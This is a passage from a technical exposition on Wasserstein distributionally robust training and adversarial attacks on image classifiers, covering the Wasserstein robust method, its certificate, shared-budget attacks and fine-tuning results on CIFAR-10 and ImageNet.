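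which extends the Euclidean result of the previous section to any norm. At order infinity every $t_i$ equals ε, and the worst case is the adversarial training loss. The running example corresponds to errors of 0 and 2 and a weight of 1, with values of 3.66 and 3.25. At order 4 the value is about 3.39. The adversary then moves the point 2 by 0.59 and the point 0 by 0.28, although the gradient at 0 is zero and the first-order approximation would leave that point where it is.

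If we measure a perturbation by its largest change to any input variable, the dual norm of the weights is the sum of their absolute values. Minimising the order-2 worst case is then the same as minimising the root mean squared error plus $\varepsilon\sum_j|\beta_j|$. This method is the square-root Lasso, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero. Unlike the ordinary Lasso, which adds the same penalty to the mean squared error, it lets the user choose the penalty strength without knowing how noisy the targets are.

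Stefansson and colleagues show that this property holds for every order from 2 to infinity. The noise level appears in both the numerator and the denominator of a fraction in their condition on the radius, so it cancels. With a suitable radius, the mean squared error in the fitted values at the training inputs, compared with the true linear model, decreases at least as fast as $1/\sqrt N$. Under further conditions on sparsity and on the inputs, it decreases as $1/N$. These rates apply to the training inputs, not to predictions for a shifted distribution. In a model with more parameters than examples, a small enough radius selects the weights with the smallest dual norm among those that fit the training data exactly. A large enough radius sets all the weights to zero.

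### Lipschitz constants of deep networks

Applying the Lipschitz penalty to a network requires the Lipschitz constant of its loss. Cranko and colleagues cite a proof that computing this constant is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every network. The penalty remains valid with any upper bound on the constant, and multiplying the constants of the layers gives one. But this product grows quickly with depth. If each of 20 layers has a constant of 1.5, the product exceeds 3,300. The true constant may be smaller, because the layers may never reach their steepest slopes for the same input and in matching directions.

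One response is to restrict the model. Parseval networks keep the weight matrices close to orthogonal, so that each layer has a Lipschitz constant of about 1. Cranko and colleagues instead used kernel classifiers. The RKHS norm of such a classifier bounds its Lipschitz constant, but loosely. The largest eigenvalue of a matrix of inner products between the classifier's partial derivatives gives a tighter bound. For the Gaussian kernel, the number of sample points needed to approximate this eigenvalue grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, and only slightly with the dimension. The resulting constraint is convex in the classifier's coefficients, so training remains a convex problem.

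They compared these classifiers with Parseval networks with three hidden layers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a 100-step iterated gradient attack. The Gaussian kernel classifier was more accurate under attack than the networks on all three data sets. A second kernel only about matched the weaker of the two networks. For CIFAR-10, all the methods received 512 features from a separate residual network, and the attack altered those features instead of the pixels, so this comparison doesn't measure robustness to altered images. For attacks of limited Euclidean length, the permitted Lipschitz constant was 100, which allows the loss to rise by as much as 100 for a perturbation of length 1. The results are therefore evidence of robustness to the attacks they ran, but not a useful certificate. In the experiments, they also chose the sample points by a local search for the steepest gradient,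 for which they had no guarantee.

The majorant program can avoid the Lipschitz constant because it accepts any function that lies above the loss at every point of the domain. If a method enforces this constraint only at sampled points, the loss may exceed the supposed majorant between them, and the upper bound then fails. A supremal convolution satisfies the constraint by construction for any penalty weight γ, as does the k-transform, which multiplies the loss by a kernel instead of subtracting a penalty. Both require finding the global maximum over $u$, but for a network, gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum.

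## Training with a fixed transport price: the Wasserstein robust method and its certificate

For a neural network, the hard part of the dual problem is the inner supremum, and its difficulty depends on the transport price γ. When γ is small, the supremum may lie far from the data point, and gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum before reaching it. When γ is large, only inputs near the data point are worth considering, and the problem can have a single local maximum. But someone who prescribes the budget ρ cannot also choose γ, because the optimal γ depends on ρ and on the model.

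Sinha and colleagues therefore give up the prescribed budget. They fix γ before training and minimise the average of the surrogate loss $l_\gamma$ from the dual formula,

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N l_\gamma(\theta,\xi_i).$$

The term $\gamma\rho$ is now a constant, so it drops out. They call this the Wasserstein robust method (WRM).

The radius thus results from training, and it shrinks as the model becomes less sensitive. Suppose training can scale the loss in the running example to $wu^2$, with $\gamma=5$ and squared distance as the transport cost. The adversary moves the point 2 to 2.5 when $w=1$, but only to 2.22 when $w=0.5$. A pointwise adversary with a limit of 0.5 would move it to 2.5 in both cases. Doubling the loss has the same effect on the adversary's moves as halving $\gamma$, so unlike a radius, a given $\gamma$ does not correspond to the same distance for every loss.

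### One training step

Each step of WRM has three parts:

1. Draw a training example $x$.
2. Starting from $u=x$, run gradient ascent on $l(\theta,u)-\gamma\|u-x\|^2$ to get a perturbed input $\hat u$.
3. Replace θ by $\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta l(\theta,\hat u)$, where α is the step size, and project back if the parameters have constraints.

Projected gradient descent training, as used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), draws examples in the same way, but its inner loop follows the gradient of the loss alone and projects the input back to within ε of $x$ after each step. WRM doesn't need this projection because its penalty adds a pull of $2\gamma(u-x)$ towards the clean input, which grows as $u$ moves away. Under WRM, an input hardly moves where the loss is nearly flat and moves a long way where it is steep. The projected gradient attack that Sinha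 and colleagues used for comparison rescales every gradient to the same length, so it pushes both kinds of input towards the ε limit.

Starting gradient ascent from the clean input is also safer in WRM. In the running example, the gradient at 0 is zero, so plain ascent from 0 stays there. For WRM with $\gamma>1$ this is the correct solution, since the penalised loss is highest at 0. The pointwise adversary would fail by staying at 0, where the loss is lowest in the interval, so implementations often start from a random point within the limit.

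Both methods use the same formula for the parameter step, which treats $\hat u$ as a constant even though it depends on θ. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* justifies this by Danskin's theorem: for continuously differentiable losses, the gradient at an inner maximiser gives a descent direction for the maximum. A small change in θ shifts the maximiser, but the inner objective is flat there, so the shift has no first-order effect on the maximum. The argument requires an actual maximiser, which projected gradient ascent on a network may not find.

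### When the inner problem has a single peak

Let $M$ again be the Lipschitz constant of the loss gradient in the input. A Taylor expansion then gives, for any $u$ and $u'$,

$$l(u')\le l(u)+\langle\nabla l(u),u'-u\rangle+\tfrac M2\|u'-u\|^2 .$$

The squared distance has an exact expansion of the same form,

$$\|u'-x\|^2=\|u-x\|^2+2\langle u-x,u'-u\rangle+\|u'-u\|^2 .$$

Write $h(u)=l(u)-\gamma\|u-x\|^2$ for the penalised loss. Subtracting γ times the second line from the first gives

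$$h(u')\le h(u)+\langle\nabla h(u),u'-u\rangle-\Big(\gamma-\tfrac M2\Big)\|u'-u\|^2 .$$

If $\gamma>M/2$, $h$ is therefore strongly concave, meaning that its graph falls below each of its tangent planes at least as fast as a fixed parabola. On a convex domain, such a function has one maximiser and no other local maxima. Sinha and colleagues give the threshold as $M$ instead of $M/2$ because they assume only that the cost rises above its tangent planes by at least half the squared distance. The squared distance, which they use as the cost in their experiments, rises twice as much. The loss $u^2$ has $M=2$, so the threshold is 1, which agrees with the earlier calculation for the running example.

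Above the threshold, gradient ascent is fast. With step size $1/(2\gamma)$, one ascent step simplifies to

$$u\;\leftarrow\;x+\frac{\nabla l(u)}{2\gamma}.$$

This step brings two different inputs closer together by a factor of at least $2\gamma/M$, so the distance to the maximiser shrinks by at least that factor each time. In the running example with $\gamma=5$, the ascent goes from 2 to 2.4, 2.48 and 2.496, approaching the maximiser at 2.5. With $\gamma=M$, 15 steps cut the distance by a factor of more than 30,000. With $\gamma=0.55M$, just above the threshold, about a quarter of the distance may remain after 15 steps.

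The same formula shows that the condition $\gamma>M/2$ can severely limit robustness. At a maximiser $u$ inside the domain, the perturbation $u-x$ equals $\nabla l(u)/(2\gamma)$, so the condition keeps its length below $\|\nabla l(u)\|/M$. If the network's loss curves sharply, $M$ is large and the guarantee covers only small perturbations.

Sinha and colleagues added bounds on $M$ for particular network architectures in a 2020 revision of their paper. They also suggest checking approximately whether the penalty outweighs the curvature by computing the matrix of second derivatives at each training point. This check measures the curvature at the clean input but not along the path to the perturbed one.

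### Convergence of training

Let $\lambda=2\gamma-M$ measure how strongly concave the inner problem is. Let $A$ be the Lipschitz constant of $\nabla_\theta l$ in θ, and let $B$ limit how fast $\nabla_\theta l$ changes with the input and $\nabla_u l$ with the parameters. The gradient of the surrogate in θ then has Lipschitz constant

$$L=A+\frac{B^2}{\lambda}.$$

The second term accounts for the moving adversary. A unit change in θ shifts the maximiser by at most $B/\lambda$, which changes the gradient by at most $B$ times that shift.

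Now let $F(\theta)$ be the expected surrogate loss under the distribution that supplies the examples, Δ an upper bound on how far $F$ can fall from its starting value, and σ² a bound on the variance of the gradients from single examples. Suppose that each inner ascent gets within δ of the maximum value. Sinha and colleagues prove that, with a suitable constant step size and at least $L\Delta/\sigma^2$ steps, $T$ steps of training satisfy

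$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\,\|\nabla F(\theta_t)\|^2\;\le\;4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta}{T}}+\frac{4B^2}{\lambda}\,\delta .$$

Quadrupling the number of steps $T$ halves the first term, which is the same rate as for ordinary training with a smooth non-convex loss. The second term does not depend on $T$, so only a more accurate inner ascent reduces it. Both terms become large as γ approaches the threshold, because λ goes to zero. The theorem guarantees a small gradient, which can also occur at a saddle point or a poor local minimum. If the loss is convex in θ, training approaches the minimum value, with an error of order $1/\sqrt T$.

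Training with a prescribed budget requires searching for γ as well. If the loss lies between $-C$ and $C$, the dual objective is at most $C$ at $\gamma=0$ and at least $\gamma\rho-C$ at any other γ, so the best γ lies between 0 and $2C/\rho$. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) derives a similar limit for a smoothed version of the dual and proves a convergence rate for a stochastic Frank-Wolfe algorithm. However, the range from 0 to $2C/\rho$ includes low values of γ, at which the inner problem may have many local maxima. Le (2025), in *Entropic smoothing and gradient approximation for Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization*, replaces the inner maximum with a soft maximum that random samples can approximate. As the smoothing vanishes, the gradients of the smoothed objective converge to subgradients of the original, which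 gives stochastic gradient methods a convergence guarantee without a fixed γ.

### Why ReLU networks fall outside the guarantee

The ReLU activation $\max(0,z)$ has a kink at zero, so no transport price γ makes the inner problem concave. Take the loss $\max(0,u)$ and a data point $x$ slightly below 0. The slope at $x$ is zero, so gradient ascent starting there does not move. But moving to $x+1/(2\gamma)$ changes the penalised loss from zero to $x+1/(4\gamma)$. Gradient ascent therefore misses a better point whenever $-1/(4\gamma)<x<0$, an interval that shrinks as γ grows but never vanishes.

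Sinha and colleagues also give a hardness result, which they credit essentially to Katz and colleagues. For some feedforward ReLU networks, finding the largest loss is NP-hard when the adversary can change each input coordinate within its own interval. The proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula has a solution, in a network's weights. The result concerns worst-case networks, and the problem may be easier for a trained network. It also assumes a strict limit on the perturbation, which corresponds to the surrogate at $\gamma=0$ on a box-shaped domain.

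Their remedy is a smooth activation, such as the exponential linear unit (ELU). It equals $z$ for positive $z$ and $e^z-1$ for negative $z$, so its slope approaches 1 from both sides of zero. With smooth activations, a large enough γ makes the inner problem concave on a bounded domain.

### The certificate and the achieved radius

Training produces a bound on the loss under distribution shift almost for free. Weak duality also holds for a ball centred on the true distribution $P_0$, and replacing the expected surrogate under $P_0$ by the training average costs a sampling term $e_N$:

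$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[l(\theta,u)]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N l_\gamma(\theta,\xi_i)+e_N .$$

With high probability this holds for every θ at once, including the θ that training selected using the same data.

The term $e_N$ is not much larger than in ordinary learning, even though the adversary chooses among infinitely many distributions. If the loss lies between $-C$ and $C$, so does the surrogate. If the losses of two models differ by at most some amount at every input, their surrogates differ by at most the same amount, because taking a supremum cannot increase the difference. The family of surrogates is therefore no richer than the family of losses. For a bounded set of $d$ parameters and a loss that is Lipschitz in them, $e_N$ is of order $\sqrt{d/N}$.

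This is still far too large for deep networks. With a million parameters and 60,000 training images, $\sqrt{d/N}$ is about 4, before multiplying by constants that include the range of the loss. Sinha and colleagues warn that the bound may be too loose for security-critical uses and suggest centring the ball on a test set. The certificate is then $\gamma\rho$ plus the average surrogate over the test examples, without $e_N$. It also covers a pointwise adversary with the same radius, though only for these examples. With cross-entropy loss, the certificate also limits the error rate, because a misclassified example gives the correct class a probability of at most one half and so has a loss of at least $\log2\approx0.69$. A certificate of 0.1 therefore means an error rate of at most about 14%.

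To see for which ρ the certificate is tightest, let $u_i$ be the maximiser for training point $\xi_i$. The achieved budget is the average cost of the adversary's moves,

$$\hat\rho=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N c(u_i,\xi_i),$$

and for squared distance the achieved radius is $\sqrt{\hat\rho}$. At $\rho=\hat\rho$, the term $\gamma\rho$ exactly cancels the penalties inside the surrogates and leaves the average loss at the perturbed points. The distribution of those points lies in the ball of budget $\hat\rho$ around the sample. It attains the bound, so on the sample the certificate is exact.

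At any other budget it is too high. As a function of ρ, the certificate for a fixed γ is a straight line of slope γ, while the true worst case on the sample is a concave curve that touches this line at $\hat\rho$. In the running example with $\gamma=5$, the average surrogate is 2.5 and $\hat\rho$ is 0.125:

| Budget ρ | Radius | Certificate | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
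| 0.125 | 0.35 | 3.13 | 3.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 3.75 | 3.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 5.00 | 4.50 |

After training, one can recompute the certificate for a different budget by changing the transport price, but lowering the price may remove the concavity that makes the surrogate computable.

The budget achieved on the training set also generalises to new data. Sinha and colleagues show that when the transport price is above the concavity threshold, this budget differs from its value under the true distribution by an amount of order $\sqrt{d/N}$, for all parameters at once.

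*Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) extends the certificate to classifiers that add Gaussian noise to their inputs. Averaging over the noise makes the loss smooth, even for a ReLU network, provided the original loss is Lipschitz. The paper also argues that adding noise cannot increase the worst-case loss, because the adversary could have chosen the same noise as a shift. This is right if the noise counts towards the transport budget, but noise added on top of the budget can raise the loss. For the loss $u^2$, for example, the noise adds its variance to the expected loss at every point.

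### The experiments of 2017

Sinha and colleagues first trained small networks, with hidden layers of 4 and 2 units, on points from a two-dimensional normal distribution. The label depended on whether a point lay inside or outside a circle of radius $\sqrt2$, and they removed the points near the circle to leave a wide gap. The ideal robust boundary is a circle in the gap, somewhat nearer its outer edge, because the inner class holds 70% of the data and an adversary gains most by pushing inner points out. They set $\gamma=2$, which made the inner problem strongly concave over the training data for the ELU network.

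WRM produced a boundary further out than those of the other methods with both ELUs and ReLUs. Its boundary was symmetric with ELUs but lopsided with ReLUs. Ordinary training and training on single-step gradient attacks gave lopsided boundaries with both activations. This agrees with the theory, although the evidence is one picture of a toy problem.

On MNIST they trained a convolutional network with ELUs, using 15 inner steps and a γ of about 0.37. The inner problem was strongly concave at 98% of the training points. They compared WRM with ordinary training and with adversarial training that used a single-step, an iterated or a projected gradient attack. To make the comparison fair, they limited each training attack to the radius that WRM had achieved, measured in Euclidean distance.

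All the methods reached at least 99% accuracy on clean test images. Under projected gradient attacks, all the adversarially trained networks made fewer errors than the ordinary one, and the WRM network made the fewest. This was true whether the attack limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation or its largest change to any pixel. Such attacks may miss the worst perturbation, so the measured rates are lower bounds on the true error rates. This is relevant here because the WRM network also had much smaller gradients near the test images, and small gradients can hinder a gradient attack without making a model robust.

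They also plotted the certificate against the worst-case loss on test data, for both the toy problem and MNIST. The two nearly coincided around the achieved radius, and the certificate was higher elsewhere. The plots show that the duality bound is tight and that the surrogate loss is similar on training and test data. However, they leave out the sampling term, so the plotted certificate is not a guaranteed bound for the population.

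In a simple TensorFlow implementation, WRM took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods. The paper's claim that WRM requires little extra computation therefore refers to the convergence rate, since each step still takes several times as long.

The last experiment used reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. The task was to balance a pole on a cart, with episodes capped at 400 time steps. In the robust version of the learning algorithm, an adversary shifts the state that follows each action towards lower reward and pays γ for the size of the shift. The simulator used for training had a single set of physical constants, and the tests changed the pole's mass or length by a factor of 2, or gravity by a factor of 5. In the original environment and the three easier ones, both policies lasted practically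 the full 400 steps. The mean episode lengths over 1,000 trials in the harder ones were:

| Change | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Shorter pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Stronger gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

These changes did not come from a Wasserstein ball, so the gains suggest that training against small shifts in state also helps against a different kind of mismatch. The only comparison was with ordinary training, because the other attacks' radius had no obvious counterpart in this setting. The robust policy also learned faster in the original environment, and the paper's tentative explanation is better exploration.

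### Larger perturbations

When γ was halved on MNIST, to about 0.18, strong concavity failed at more than 10% of the training points. Sinha and colleagues found that differences between the methods then became less apparent, and they describe WRM in this range as a heuristic like the others. Lowering γ further also brought diminishing gains in robustness against a fixed attack.

A second comparison was less favourable to WRM. The rivals trained against attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel, while WRM kept its squared Euclidean cost. With a small training budget, all the methods performed about equally. With a large one, WRM did better than its rivals on clean images and under imperceptible attacks, but worse under strong attacks, especially those with a per-pixel limit.

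Changing WRM's cost to match the per-pixel attack removes the guarantee for every γ. The new cost is the square of the largest pixel change, so it stays the same when a smaller change to another pixel grows slightly. It therefore adds no curvature in that direction and cannot make the inner problem strongly concave. For this cost, the WRM paper proposes a heuristic that alternates a gradient step on the loss with a step that reduces every pixel change above a common cap to that cap. Networks trained with this heuristic followed the same pattern, with weaker results than the rivals under strong attacks.

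## Later Wasserstein training methods for deep networks and their measured robustness

The Wasserstein robust method needs a large transport penalty γ for gradient ascent to find each worst-case perturbation, but a large penalty also keeps the perturbations small. Later methods allow larger perturbations and mostly do without the robustness certificate. Their robustness is measured as the network's accuracy under attack, which is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy.

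Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. The attacker may usually change each pixel value by at most 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, or apply a perturbation of Euclidean length at most 0.5. The standard pointwise test is AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. RobustBench, a public collection of networks, lists their accuracy under AutoAttack.

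### Soft limits and reweighting

Bui and colleagues showed that ordinary adversarial training is DRO with a transport cost that becomes infinite beyond the distance ε. Their own training method makes the cost beyond ε finite, so a perturbed input may leave the ε-ball if the loss there is high enough. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, analyse costs of the form

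$$c(u,x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \|u-x\|\le\varepsilon,\\ \psi(\|u-x\|-\varepsilon) & \text{if } \|u-x\|>\varepsilon,\end{cases}$$

where the function ψ sets the penalty for leaving the ball and changing a label still has infinite cost. The inner ascent then follows the loss alone inside the ball and meets a penalty outside it, with no projection back to the boundary.

In the running example, with $\psi(t)=t^2$ and $\gamma=11$, the adversary moves the point 0 to 0.55 and the point 2 to 2.75, whereas the pointwise adversary moves them only to 0.5 and 2.5. The overshoot is five times as large for the point 2 because the loss is five times as steep at 2.5 as at 0.5. Birrell and Shen prove that for a loss with Lipschitz constant $L$, the surrogate exceeds the pointwise worst case by at most $\gamma\psi^*(L/\gamma)$, where $\psi^*(s)=\sup_{t\ge0}[st-\psi(t)]$. For $\psi(t)=t^2$ this bound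 is $L^2/(4\gamma)$, so the method approaches ordinary adversarial training as $\gamma$ increases.

One could also adjust γ during training by descent on the dual objective, which raises γ whenever the adversary's perturbations exceed the transport budget.

A further extension lets the adversary change the weights of the examples as well as their positions. An OT-regularised divergence (OT stands for optimal transport) measures the cheapest way to reach a distribution $Q$ by first reweighting the data and then moving them:

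$$D(Q,\hat P)=\inf_{\eta}\big\{\mathrm{KL}(\eta\,\|\,\hat P)+W_c(Q,\eta)\big\},$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and η is the reweighted data distribution. Other f-divergences can take its place. For a ball of radius ρ, the dual is

$$\inf_{\gamma>0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\gamma\log\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\exp\big(l_\gamma(\xi_i)/\gamma\big)\Big\}.$$

The surrogate $l_\gamma$ is the same as in the ordinary transport dual, so the inner search does not change, but the parameter step now weights each perturbed example in proportion to $\exp(l_\gamma(\xi_i)/\gamma)$.

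With squared distance as the cost and $\rho=0.25$, the adversary in the running example puts about 72% of the weight on the point 2 and moves it to 2.46. The expected loss is about 4.34, compared with 3.66 when the adversary can only move points.

Birrell and Shen report that, in earlier papers' experiments, soft limits improved robustness and reweighting improved it further, including for TRADES and MART. Reweighting concentrates training on the examples with the highest loss, which may be the most informative, but mislabelled examples also tend to have a high loss.

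### One budget for a whole test set

All these methods can train against an adversary with an average budget, but for years researchers tested the resulting networks only with pointwise attacks. In 2023, Bai and colleagues introduced an attack that matches the order-2 Wasserstein ball. It perturbs the whole test set at once while keeping the mean squared perturbation at or below $\varepsilon^2$.

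Each step computes the loss gradient for every test image, then moves each image by the order-2 rule given earlier, in proportion to the size of its gradient. It then projects the whole perturbed set back onto the ball. For order infinity and a per-pixel limit, this procedure reduces to the usual projected gradient attack.

The choice of loss matters much more here than in a pointwise attack. The logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is positive for a correct prediction, has a slope of size $1/(1+e^m)$, which is 0.95 at $m=-3$ and 0.047 at $m=3$. In a linear model, an order-2 attacker who follows this loss moves the misclassified example about 20 times as far as the correct one and uses about 400 times as much of the squared-distance budget on it, although moving it cannot cause a new error. A pointwise attacker can also perturb a misclassified image needlessly, but this doesn't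 weaken the attack on other images.

Bai and colleagues therefore modified a loss from AutoAttack, the difference of logits ratio. For a correctly classified image with class scores $z$, true class $y$ and sorted scores $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge z_{(3)}$, their rectified version is

$$-\frac{z_y-z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

For a misclassified image it is zero. The gradient there is also zero, and the attacker uses no budget on that image.

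These are the average accuracies of RobustBench networks under each attack:

| Attack | Per-pixel radius 8/255 | Euclidean radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, AutoAttack | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| Shared budget, cross-entropy | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| Shared budget, original logits ratio | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| Shared budget, rectified logits ratio | 45.46% | 61.69% |

An adversary with a shared budget is at least as strong as a pointwise one, so an accuracy of 79% means only that the attack failed. With the rectified loss, accuracy is lower than under AutoAttack by 12 points for the per-pixel radius and 14 points for the Euclidean radius.

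The same first-order approach gives a quick estimate of accuracy without an iterated attack. Let $C$ and $W$ be the mean losses on correctly classified and misclassified images. If the clean accuracy is $A$, the average loss is $V_0=AC+(1-A)W$. Suppose that an attack turns some correct images into errors but leaves $C$ and $W$ roughly unchanged. If the average loss rises to $V_\varepsilon$, the new accuracy is $(W-V_\varepsilon)/(W-C)$. Replacing $V_\varepsilon$ by the gradient expansion $V_0+\varepsilon G$ gives

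$$\frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}}\approx1-\frac{\varepsilon G}{W-V_0}.$$

Bai and colleagues prove that, if the classes are well separated, this is a lower bound up to an error that becomes negligible relative to ε as ε shrinks. Computing their bounds for 100 images took at most 1.5 seconds, compared with 3 to 40 minutes for AutoAttack. But at the usual pointwise radius of 8/255, the computed bound was above the measured accuracy for some networks, so it is not a certificate at that radius.

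### The worst error rate and the worst loss

For the error rate, the worst case over a Wasserstein ball has an exact description. Let $d_i$ be the distance from data point $i$ to the nearest input that the model misclassifies, with $d_i=0$ if the model already gets the point wrong. The worst-case error rate is

$$\max_{v}\sum_{i=1}^N v_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le v_i\le\frac1N,\quad\sum_{i=1}^N d_i^{\,p}\,v_i\le\varepsilon^p,$$

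where $v_i$ is the mass from point $i$ that ends up misclassified. This is a fractional knapsack problem, and a greedy rule solves it: take the points in order of distance until the budget runs out, and split the last one if necessary. The earlier example of four images, with a worst-case error rate of 75.9%, is an instance.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, use this description to identify the classifiers with the lowest worst-case error against an order-1 adversary. For a small enough radius ε, the adversary can move only part of the weight of the correctly classified point closest to being misclassified. If all points have equal weight, the worst-case error rate is the ordinary error rate plus $\varepsilon/\eta$, where η is the distance from that point to the nearest misclassified input. Minimising this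 for small ε selects, among the classifiers with the fewest training errors, the one with the largest margin η. With a larger radius, the best classifier maximises the average margin over some fraction of the data, namely the points with the smallest margins.

For linear classifiers, the problem becomes a regularised loss. The dual of the knapsack problem at order 1 is

$$\inf_{t>0}\Big\{\varepsilon t+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max(0,\,1-t\,d_i)\Big\}.$$

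A linear classifier with weights $w$ has $d_i=\max(0,y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle)/\|w\|_*$. Only the direction of $w$ affects the predictions, so we can rescale the weights to $\beta=tw/\|w\|_*$, which has dual norm $t$. Minimising over $w$ and $t$ together is then the same as minimising

$$\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\min\big\{1,\;\max(0,\,1-y_i\langle\beta,x_i\rangle)\big\}$$

over β. The expression in braces is the ramp loss, which is the hinge loss with a cap at 1. DRO with the uncapped hinge loss has the same penalty $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$, but an example with margin −10 then contributes 11 to the sum instead of 1. A few mislabelled examples can therefore dominate the hinge objective. In Ho-Nguyen and Wright's experiments, the ramp objective was more robust to such examples.

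The cap makes the objective non-convex, but standard descent methods seemed to find the global minimum in the researchers' experiments. The researchers also prove that this minimum is the only stationary point for a class of spherically symmetric distributions.

Deep networks usually train on cross-entropy, which has no upper bound. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) ask when the worst-case expected loss ranks classifiers in the same order as the worst-case error rate. They prove that the two rankings agree for all data sets, radii and pairs of classifiers only if the loss is a positive multiple of the zero-one loss (1 for an error and 0 otherwise), plus a constant that may depend on the label. A loss that falls as correct predictions become more confident, such as cross-entropy, does not have this form.

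Le and colleagues prove that, for cross-entropy and many margin-based losses, a classifier with a worst-case error rate near 100% can have a lower worst-case loss than one with a worst-case error rate of zero. Such reversals exist at every positive radius and every order. A simple example has one image, ten classes and two classifiers whose scores do not depend on the input, so perturbations have no effect. The first classifier scores the true class barely above nine equal rivals, so it is always right, but its cross-entropy is close to $\log10\approx2.30$. The second scores the true class just below one rival and far above the other eight, so it is always wrong, but its cross-entropy is close to $\log2\approx0.69$.

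The certificate from the previous section still bounds the worst-case error rate, though perhaps loosely. The theorem doesn't show how often trained networks are ranked differently. Le and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 network with eight others on the full test set and highlighted one that had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy under attack, at orders 1, 2 and infinity. Their larger reversals, with error rates of 0 and 100%, used single images chosen to produce them.

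Since the knapsack problem is easy once the distances are known, Le and colleagues built an attack around it. For each image and several rival classes, they step in the direction that raises the rival's score most relative to the true class. When the prediction changes, they repeatedly halve the segment between the last correct input and the first wrong one, which brings the error closer to the original image. A linear program then decides which images to move under the shared budget. They tested one ResNet-18 network per data set, with a radius of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the others. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

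| Data set | No attack | Pointwise, AutoAttack | Order 2, attack of 2023 | Order 2, new attack | Order 1, lowest found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.59 | 55.54 | 46.71 | 25.19 | 12.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.45 | 27.68 | 14.52 | 4.09 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet | 52.92 | 25.26 | 15.26 | 2.65 | 0.00 |

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 is thus about 30 points lower under the shared budget than under the pointwise attack, whereas the earlier method found a difference of only 9 points. The mean accuracy of ten CIFAR-10 networks under the new order-2 attack was 29.52%. An accuracy of zero at order 1 means that the average distance from a test image to an input the network gets wrong is at most ε.

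The improvement comes from both the linear program and the new search. Applying the linear program to candidates from the 2023 attack, generated at ε and 4ε and then refined by halving, reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 46.71% to 31.42%. The new search reduced it further to 25.19%. Splitting an image's mass contributes almost nothing, because an optimal solution splits at most one image.

The new search takes 16 steps of length ε/4, so it can change a pixel by up to 32/255, which is about an eighth of the full range and easily visible. It also places no bounds on pixel values, whereas Bai and colleagues keep them between 0 and 1, so some of the extra errors may come from inputs that are not valid images.

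### Fine-tuning against a shared budget

A network that has only trained against pointwise attacks can lose much of its accuracy under a shared budget. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, try to repair this with a short period of extra training. They start from TRADES and let the perturbations in its penalty term range over an order-2 ball:

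$$\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)+\beta\sup_{\pi}\mathbb E_\pi\big[\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(u))\big].$$

Here CE is cross-entropy, $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's output, and the supremum is over transport plans π from the data with mean squared distance at most $\varepsilon^2$. In practice the two players use different losses. The attacker maximises the rectified logits ratio, to avoid using budget on examples the network already misclassifies. The network minimises cross-entropy, because the rectified loss is flat for misclassified examples and so gives no gradient for correcting them.

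Training in small batches raises a further problem, since the budget belongs to the whole training set. Let $G$ be the root mean squared gradient over that set and $G_B$ the same quantity for batch $B$. The batch receives the radius

$$\varepsilon_B=\varepsilon\,\frac{G_B}{G}.$$

For fixed network weights and batches of equal size, the mean of $\varepsilon_B^2$ is exactly $\varepsilon^2$, so the batches together stay within the overall budget. $G$ changes with every weight update, so the method estimates it before each batch from a random 10% of the training set, then runs 20 attack steps on the batch of 512 images. With 40,000 training images, the estimate takes about as much computation as eight additional attack steps.

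This approximation weakens the attack for some networks. The original TRADES network had an accuracy of 70.61% under the pointwise attack, 63.99% with a separate budget for each batch and 57.56% with the full shared budget, so the batch version achieved only about half of the full attack's additional reduction in accuracy. Against the two networks trained on 20 million synthetic images, the batch version was almost as strong as the full attack.

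Bai and colleagues fine-tuned five RobustBench networks for at most 20 epochs, that is, passes through the data, using only CIFAR-10 images. They tried two approaches: training a new last layer, or adding a little noise to all the weights and training the whole network. The table shows accuracies in per cent before and after, for the best configuration of each network and a per-pixel radius of 8/255:

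| Original training | No attack | Pointwise attack | Shared budget, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 only | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 |
| Data filtering, CIFAR-10 only | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 |
| External photographs added | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 |
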